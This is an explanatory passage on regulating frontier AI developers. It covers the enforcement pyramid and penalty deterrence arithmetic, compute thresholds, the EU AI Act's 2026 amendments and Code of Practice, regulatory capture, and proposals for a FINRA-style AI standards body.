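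Finally, rules can respond to what the public wants. People might become less willing to accept a given risk even if nobody has learned anything new about the models. A regulator would then need a reliable way to find out what people think, such as public consultation, and some grounds for refusing when a majority wants something unfair. Responding to the public can conflict with responding to conduct, since the leniency that persuades a developer to cooperate may look outrageous to people who want the developer punished.

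### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long argument over whether companies obey only when threatened or whether persuasion is enough. They recommended "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again.

Ayres and Braithwaite favoured this strategy because companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed managers of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that some spent money on obeying a rule even when the risk of punishment was close to zero. Treating such people as crooks insults them and makes them less willing to comply. But firms that care only about profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War and concluded that 20 per cent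 of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey if the 5 per cent faced a credible threat. These figures were an administrator's impression, but they explain why punishing a few firms might affect the rest.

The pyramid puts tit for tat into practice. It is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. It might work as follows for the skipped test.

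1. An official explains why the test matters and asks the developer to run it.
2. If nothing happens, the regulator sends a formal warning with a deadline.
3. If the deadline passes, the regulator imposes a fine.
4. If the developer still refuses, prosecutors bring criminal charges.
5. The regulator suspends the developer's permission to offer the model.
6. As a last resort, it withdraws that permission for good.

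The middle steps matter as much as the top one. A regulator that can only ban a model used by millions of people is very unlikely to ban it over a late report, and the developer knows this. But Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that a more severe final penalty would let officials settle more cases by talking. They point to a study of 96 Australian regulators that identified a group of "benign big guns", agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used. The study shows that great power and restraint in using it often go together, but it could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite later added, in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005), that strong enforcement powers are expensive.

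A similar pyramid covers whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes breaches. The next level is ordinary government rules. California's AI law resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

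The EU has a fuller set of steps. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets them out for products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can ask for information, then demand it, then inspect the developer's European premises. It can also accept promises from the developer and make them binding. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine, followed by daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover could owe about $1.4 million a day. The inspection power is limited because most frontier developers keep their main offices outside the Union.

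### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the developer gains $20 million by skipping the test, perhaps because it launches before a rival, and officials catch such omissions one time in five. If it cares only about money and the worst that can happen is a penalty *F*, it runs the test when

0.2 × *F* > $20 million,

which means when *F* is above $100 million.

California's maximum fine is far below that. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) puts it at $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), skipping the test would be a violation only if the developer's own framework had promised it or the developer lied about it. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose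 them since August 2026.

| Law and developer | Maximum penalty | Average cost if officials catch one in five | Gain left after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, any large developer | $1 million | $0.2 million | $19.8 million |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| EU, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | $60 million | None |

The EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter a violation once a developer's turnover passes about $3.3 billion. In California, better detection would not solve the problem, because a developer certain of paying $1 million would still be $19 million ahead. A court might count several violations in one episode, but it would have to count more than 100 for the total fine to deter the developer.

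The last column also shows how strong the developer's other motives for testing have to be. Let *a* be the value that the developer puts on all of these, such as its acceptance that it ought to test. It complies when 0.2*F* + *a* > $20 million. In California *a* has to exceed $19.8 million, or 99 per cent of that threshold. For the $10 billion company in Europe, *a* could be zero if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the average cost would fall to $6 million and *a* would have to exceed $14 million.

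Stricter oversight after a first offence can fill some of the gap. If a developer caught once had to let outside testers examine its next ten releases, at $11 million each in fees and delay, getting caught would cost it an extra $110 million. That is enough to deter the first offence without any fine. California's law gives nobody the power to order this testing.

California's legislators had considered tougher penalties. A California Legislature analysis shows that they cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Even $10 million would have been far too low. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model and raised the limit for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for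 later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million and the next $300 million.

All these sums depend on the one-in-five figure, which nobody knows in practice. Baldwin and Black found the same problem in fisheries. If officials really caught one omission in twenty, the penalty would have to be above $400 million, and a regulator that never audited at random could not find out that the rate was so low.

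### Where the pyramid fits AI badly

Tit for tat works best when the same parties meet repeatedly, as they would in AI regulation, where a few developers release new models several times a year. But it is poorly suited to the most serious risks. Baldwin and Black point out that it may not be feasible to start with persuasion and escalate from there when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a regulator learns that a developer has released a model able to help design a pathogen, it should probably suspend the model that day and discuss the developer's motives later.

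They also doubt that regulators are always the main influence on a firm. Competition may matter more, and a developer worried about losing its lead to a rival may barely notice a warning letter. Firms can also receive conflicting messages when several agencies regulate them. An American developer that hears from California, New York, the Commerce Department and Brussels may not know whose disapproval to worry about.

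The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects to the pyramid on grounds of fairness. Punishment depends on whether a firm cooperates, and the harm it did may count for little. A developer that skipped a vital test and apologised might get a warning, while one that filed a report late, harming no one, and argued about it might get a fine. Guidelines could set a minimum response for each kind of breach, and for AI they probably should, because a developer with good lawyers can learn to sound cooperative.

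### Ways of updating a rule

Regulators can adapt enforcement to each firm while the rule itself goes out of date. Legislators have several ways to keep rules current, which differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

| Method | Who makes the change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The old rule stays |
| Code of practice | Officials, outside experts and companies | The old code stays |
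| Technical standard | Standards organisations, often at a government's request | Companies must interpret the law themselves |
| Review clause | Officials report, and legislators decide | The old rule stays |
| Expiry date | Legislators, by renewing the rule | The rule lapses |

Under the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The power to make delegated acts lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal, so the expiry date is only a mild limit.

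An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it gives the rule's opponents an advantage, because they only have to block renewal. In a divided legislature, an AI safety rule might expire even if most members want to keep it. A review clause doesn't force legislators to act, so officials can recommend a change every year and be ignored.

Technical standards turn broad duties into instructions that engineers can follow. A company that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. To allow for later changes, Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from medical regulation, in which a developer lists the changes it expects to make and regulators approve the plan in advance. The developer could then make those changes without a new assessment, but the plan would not cover changes that nobody foresaw.

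### How a fixed number ages

The thresholds for training computation show why updating rules matters. The EU sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. California's law covers models above 10²⁶ and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds only the EU threshold.

A fixed threshold becomes too high in one respect as developers learn to get more from the same computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the computation needed after *t* months to match a model that first took 10²⁶ operations would be

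10²⁶ × (½)^(*t*/8).

By the end of 2027, 27 months after California passed its law in September 2025, a developer could match a model that had only just qualified at that time using about 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold. Companies can also make a small model stronger by training it on a larger model's answers or by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a count of training operations largely leaves out both.

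Computing power also becomes cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. A fixed threshold can therefore include ordinary models while leaving out dangerous ones. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models but leave out more of the dangerous ones.

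Legislators have good reasons for using a computation threshold to decide which AI models a law covers. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but may not learn what the model can do until afterwards. California's law directs the state's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more accurate but would meet these criteria less well. The best arrangement may be to use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

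The two laws also differ in who can change the number. In Europe, the Commission can change it and can also apply the stricter duties to a model that falls below it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them. Under SB 1047, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a new state office would have set the number itself from 2027. That would have been quicker, but it would also have let unelected officials decide which companies the law covered.

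### What the EU postponed

The AI Act's strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. National Law Review calls this the Act's first substantive amendment and warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

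In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, wanted to pause the high-risk rules. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November. More than 120 civil society groups objected to the wider package of digital reforms as a serious retreat on fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but opposed several of the cuts.

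The critics had some success. The Commission wanted to drop providers' duty to register systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules, but legislators kept it in a shorter form. They also kept a weaker version of companies' duty to train their staff about AI. Negotiators had hoped to agree by late April 2026, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Machinery makers ended up with separate rules for their sector.

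The same regulation made the law stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems designed to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators cited the widespread use of "nudification" apps. This looks like a good kind of responsiveness, because people were suffering a harm that the original bans did not clearly cover.

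The case for the delay is more mixed. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities needed to apply the rules. Both were real problems, but companies could have followed the Act without the standards, at greater cost and with less certainty, and governments had caused part of the delay.

The delay will also have effects after 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, while an identical system launched a month later would have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

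### How often should rules change?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One is changing the rules so often that his subjects cannot use them to guide their actions. Fuller thought that governing by rules treats people as able to understand and follow them, and that a ruler who keeps changing the rules stops treating people this way.

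Frequent rule changes burden developers. A developer that needs four months to adapt to each new testing rule spends two-thirds of its time adapting if the rule changes every six months, but a sixth if it changes every two years. Frequent changes also favour large companies, which can afford staff to track them.

A stable rule still guides conduct badly if it regulates the wrong thing. If the law requires an outdated test, a developer can run it carefully and comply without protecting anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators should rely more on persuasion in industries that change too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That may be sensible for minor matters, but it leaves developers unsure what their most important duties require.

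Fuller's principles support arguments both for and against the European delay. Rex also fails by demanding the impossible, and a company cannot get a required outside assessment if no assessor exists. However, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that slower competitors saved, and all of them learned that a deadline might move. The Commission's proposal would have made this worse by tying the start date to the availability of supporting standards, within an outer limit. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies could at least plan around.

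Much of the conflict between stability and responsiveness disappears if different parts of a law change at different speeds. The duty to test for catastrophic risks could stay the same for decades, while officials revise the list of tests once a year on a known date. A new threshold could apply only to models whose training starts at least six months later. Regulators would still need an emergency power for urgent dangers, but if they used it every few months, the rules would again change too often for developers to follow.

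## Building rules on developers' norms, and the risk of capture

Officials who revise a list of required tests every year need new tests, and developers' staff have usually invented them first. Borrowing these tests makes sense because they already work on real models, engineers know how to run them, and a company can hardly call its own practice impossible. But a regulator who borrows everything from the industry risks requiring only what companies were willing to do anyway.

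### From company policy to law

Most rules for frontier developers began as company policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It named dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards the company would need before deploying a model that had them. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

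Legislators then made the promise a legal duty. Under California's 2025 law, a large developer's framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the security of the model's weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of models used only internally. The law sets no standard for how good these arrangements must be. By August 2026 three states had laws requiring safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI wants Congress to set a federal minimum that every published framework would have to meet.

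California's law sets no minimum standard, but it does make promises harder to drop. In early 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, partly because its competitors were moving so fast. A company may still weaken its framework, but if the change is significant, it must now publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

Legislators who want rules that every developer will accept tend to copy the practices that developers share. Suppose one company tests its models for hacking and weapons assistance, a second for hacking and deception, and a third only for hacking. A law based on common practice would require only the hacking test. It would be much easier to pass than a law based on the best practice for each danger, which would require all three tests and so make every company add at least one.

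### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI in broad terms, so in September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a more detailed code of practice. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

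The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test each model and write a report. Most of this is familiar from the companies' own policies. The important additions are that the developer must send the report to the AI Office before release and that outsiders must normally evaluate the model too.

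One of the two changes that caused the most argument during drafting concerned large-scale discrimination. Early drafts included it among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Under the final Code, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which ones count.

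The other dispute was over outside testing. In February 2025 Google's Kent Walker called the draft Code "a step in the wrong direction" and criticised its requirement for third-party testing. Meta objected too. The drafters kept the requirement but allowed exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has made a genuine search and found nobody qualified.

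By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, and have to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

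### How to recognise capture

The American economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This happens because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a weak rule saves five companies a total of $100 million and the cost falls evenly on 100 million people, each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists, while each person loses a dollar and hardly anyone complains. Stigler expected established companies to ask for regulation, particularly rules that keep out new competitors.

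Stigler's theory makes it too easy to see capture everywhere. Regulators often do what companies ask because the companies are right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter, who also wrote the history of the FDA's reputation, and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard that critics must meet to establish capture. (He is not the Moss who wrote about digital regulators.)

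1. State the public interest that the rule should serve, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Show that the rule, or its enforcement, shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry tried to bring about the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused it.

Capture requires that industry influence change what a regulator does and that the change harm the public. If a developer proves that a required test wrongly flags harmless chemistry questions as weapons research, and officials correct the test, the regulator is being responsive, because the change does not harm the public. If officials stop running the test because they are short of staff, the public is harmed, but this is not capture because the industry did not cause it.

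Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has made the regulation worse, but the public still gains from having it.

The AI Act defines the public interest for the Code as a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, along with support for innovation. The remaining steps are harder.

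| What happened | Did the Code move away from the Act's aims? | Did the industry cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters took discrimination off the list of risks that developers must always assess | Arguably, for fundamental rights | Unclear |
| Drafters allowed exceptions to outside testing | Somewhat, depending on how developers use them | Plausibly, since Google and Meta had attacked the requirement |
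| Developers had workshops with the drafters that other participants did not | Not by itself | Developers used the access, but others arranged it |

The drafters had a defensible legal reason for the change on discrimination. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. That reading of the Act is open to dispute, but it would be a reason for the change even if no company had asked for it.

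In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers could talk to the drafters in dedicated workshops, while civil society groups had fewer chances to discuss the text. Their evidence shows unequal access, which is a good reason to suspect capture. To show that capture happened, the campaigners would also need to link what developers said in those workshops to a specific change that made the text worse.

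On the public evidence, the exceptions to outside testing are the most likely example of weak capture. The case for strong capture is poor, since without the Code developers would have interpreted the Act's broad phrases themselves. Meta's refusal suggests that the Code places some burden on companies, although a company may also refuse a mild rule in the hope of getting a milder one.

Comparing drafts can also mislead, because it uses the first draft as the measure of the public interest. Experts who expect to bargain may start by asking for too much. Companies may also have influenced the first draft, and comparing it with later ones would not reveal that.

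California's law is arguably a clearer example. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. Companies had lobbied hard against the bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, so its sponsor had good reason to fear another veto. All three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions plausibly hold for the removal of the audits. But Californians still got a law that requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, so this would be weak capture.

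### What experts have noticed

Wei, Ezell and colleagues made an early attempt to study the problem systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. The channels that came up most often were:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
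| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Stigler, by contrast, mainly feared rules that shut out competitors. The top result also makes the blind spot in comparing drafts more serious, because agenda-setting happens before anyone writes a draft.

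The study records what 17 people believed and doesn't measure how often any channel changed a rule. Experts may mention agenda-setting because it is easy to suspect and hard to disprove. The reports on the Code are newer and are based on particular meetings and texts, but they come from campaign groups that already opposed the industry's influence.

Political spending since the interviews makes it harder to speak of a single industry interest. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A rule that is a victory for one developer can therefore be a defeat for another. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics alleging capture should name the companies that wanted a change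 and show what those companies did.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

The most ambitious plan for building on developers' expertise comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States create the Frontier AI Standards Body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

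The Frontier AI Standards Body would write tests for dangerous abilities and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Models would count as "frontier" based on a set of benchmarks, whether they were open or closed and regardless of their country of origin. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the tests would become compulsory once they had proved effective. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

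Industry would probably provide most of the money, because computing power for testing is expensive and testers could earn far more at the companies. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not say how many seats the companies would have, who would choose the independent members, or who would decide when the voluntary period ends.

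The idea predates Hassabis's proposal. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing it in April and notes that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". The proposal soon had supporters among Google's rivals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had opposed most AI regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, said it appealed as a middle option between leaving the market alone and controlling it from above.

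When competitors agree this readily on their own regulator, Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit gives reason to look closely. But their agreement may also have an honest explanation. A developer that delays its model for two weeks of testing loses customers to one that doesn't, so all of them might prefer a rule that binds everyone.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Claims Journal reported in July that this plan would give both banks and AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. Wall Street firms worry about AI-assisted hacking, and they could press for stricter tests than the developers would choose. The White House had not decided how to fund the body, what it would test or how much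 the SEC would do.

The plan seems to have made little public progress since then. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as reportedly considering it. The three main bills before Congress in early December would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange and existing self-regulator, has on its own initiative asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (1 December 2026). The standards would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, with public reports. If they are conditions for listing shares, they will bind only companies that choose this exchange, and a developer that dislikes them can list elsewhere.

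### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress let stockbrokers regulate themselves through a national association under the SEC's supervision. FINRA took over that role in 2007. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund FINRA through fees based on factors such as their income, staff and trading. FINRA's board decides separately how to spend the money from fines, as it did in March 2026 for the previous year's fines (FINRA, 2026).

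Stockbrokers cannot realistically leave FINRA, their self-regulatory body. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, observes that most firms that deal with the public must belong to it to do business. "Self-regulation" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because a firm that objects to the rules still has to obey them and pay for their enforcement.

Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval after public comment. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), for example, published a proposal to amend two FINRA rules on how companies raise money. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Congress strengthened the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulators had performed poorly. Cato says the SEC moved from holding its power in reserve to supervising self-regulators directly.

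FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive, according to a release on Business Wire. Member firms elect some of the industry governors. Governors lose their seats if they no longer fit the category they were chosen for, so a public member who takes a job with a broker has to leave.

The public majority resulted from a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the exchange that FINRA's predecessor then ran. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and suggested that the dealers were cooperating to protect their profits. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had too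 much influence over the organization. The SEC ordered it to include more independent representatives in its governance.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse its public-majority governance rules. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two on a board of 13 to 20 members. That small margin matters when members vote as blocs.

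| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executive | If everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 12 | 10 | 1 | Public members can outvote all the others together |
| Proposed, smallest | 5 | 7 | 1 | Industry members can outvote all the others together |
| Proposed, largest | 9 | 10 | 1 | Industry members can at least force a tie |

FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that professional staff decide whom to punish, that the SEC still supervises it, and that governors from more kinds of firm would bring useful knowledge. The audit committee would keep its public majority. The SEC was still considering the request in late November.

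The Nasdaq argument is reasonable, but FINRA examines and punishes the firms that would control its board. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the new board was likely to serve investors worse and that member firms pushed for it. FINRA is already becoming more lenient in some ways. It is extending the time between examinations from four years to six for certain firms and settling more problems informally, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. A regulator might do that to concentrate on the worst offenders or because its members want less scrutiny, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which.

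FINRA's critics disagree about how much control the industry should have over it. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, thinks the industry has too much, and wants Congress to require a smaller board with a public majority and public appointment of its members. The Republican Lisa McClain seems to think the industry has too little. At a congressional hearing, she complained that staff, "not industry members", write the rules and can end someone's career (InvestmentNews, *FINRA remains under pressure*). Both complain that FINRA escapes the kind of accountability that federal agencies face.

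FINRA's enforcement record is mixed. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA had not applied a new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year it could do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in investment disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

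### Would the model suit AI?

Funding is the most obvious concern. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate their investments, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

This suggests that whether a company can stop paying matters most. FINRA's members can't. It has more than 3,000 of them, so the average firm supplies about 0.03 per cent of the fees, though large firms pay far more. Suppose five developers each give an AI body $40 million a year. If one leaves after a critical report, the body loses a fifth of its budget. Any of them could leave during Hassabis's voluntary period, and the body's first directors would know that when they wrote their first reports.

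A compulsory levy would remove most of this threat. If Congress charged developers 0.1 per cent of their revenue, and their combined revenue were $100 billion, the levy would raise $100 million a year, ten times the budget of the US testing centre. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and keep all AI company money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. The proposal doesn't identify who would fund the work of defining safety. If the alternative is a foundation that may change its priorities next year, a fixed levy looks safer.

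A levy does not solve the problem of who sits on the board. The same authors warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. They wrote in July that FINRA guards against industry control by giving public governors a majority, but four months later FINRA asked to end that majority. A statute could set the balance of public and industry members on an AI body's board, so that only Congress could change it.

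To protect findings that are sensitive for national security, the authors suggest publishing simple ratings, giving developers the detailed findings in confidence and classifying only the most dangerous details. Publishing results also helps outsiders detect capture, as when economists caught Nasdaq's dealers by studying public prices. If an AI body classified most of its results, outsiders could not tell whether a model had earned its pass or the tester had been lenient.

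Some of the objections apply to any tester. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and most of them work for developers. Benchmarks become too easy, and developers change their models after testing. The Council on Foreign Relations piece recommends long-term careers for evaluators, rules on their taking jobs at developers, and continuous monitoring in place of a certificate for one version of a model. It also recommends that developers commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. Kahn reports that Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, wants independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

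Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation reply that capture is already a problem. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies have enormous influence over AI policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organisation would replace this with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a role. The organisation could also pay its staff more than the government can. This argument is a good answer to anyone who compares the organisation with a perfect regulator, but it slightly overstates the case, because companies that sit on a board can still lobby Congress.

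The legal scholar Kevin Frazier takes the argument for private expertise seriously but considers it incomplete. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises his view that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers. One barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency controls it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision.

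Such a delay could matter a great deal for AI. If the body fails a model after a 30-day test and the SEC takes six months to review the result, the dispute may outlast the model's commercial life. A law could keep the model off the market during the review, which would protect the public but make a mistaken test very expensive for the developer. It could also create a special panel to decide such disputes within days.

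In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, because the federal agency in charge still makes the important decisions. A supervised AI body could probably satisfy that test on paper. But the SEC's staff know about company accounts and share trading, and they would struggle to judge whether someone had tested a model for deception correctly. Congress would have to give the supervising agency its own AI experts, or its approval would mean little. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably also dismiss the people who lead that agency.

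*Governing AI Without Agencies* regards competition law as the main legal limit on self-regulation in AI. Competitors that agree to delay their products usually break the law. If the body coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests it might, it would therefore need close government supervision or explicit permission from Congress. Customers also need this safeguard, since rivals could use a "safety" pause to keep prices high.

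Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes an alternative in which governments license several private regulators and require companies to hire one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. This addresses Hadfield and Clark's worry that relying on industry for technical standards leaves decisions about values to people voters did not choose. It also brings back the rating agencies' problem, because a developer can look for the most lenient regulator. The scheme depends on officials who can tell when a private regulator's clients are missing the required results and are willing to revoke its licence.

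### Separating accountants from their funders

International accounting standards show how a private body can take industry money while limiting industry's influence. Companies in more than 100 countries use these standards to calculate their profits. Until 2001, representatives of accounting associations wrote them part-time. A reform that year created the International Accounting Standards Board, with mostly full-time members, and put separate trustees in charge of appointing those members and raising money, so the members would not have to ask for donations from the companies whose accounts their standards affected.

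In early 2001, soon after the new arrangement began, the trustees asked Enron, an American energy company, for a donation. According to an email that Senate investigators later released, Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether a donation would bring any access to the people involved in setting the rules. Enron never paid, and it collapsed that December in one of the largest accounting frauds in history. The email shows that a donor might hope for access, but it doesn't show that the trustees would have granted it. The trustees have since raised more of their money from national levies and public bodies.

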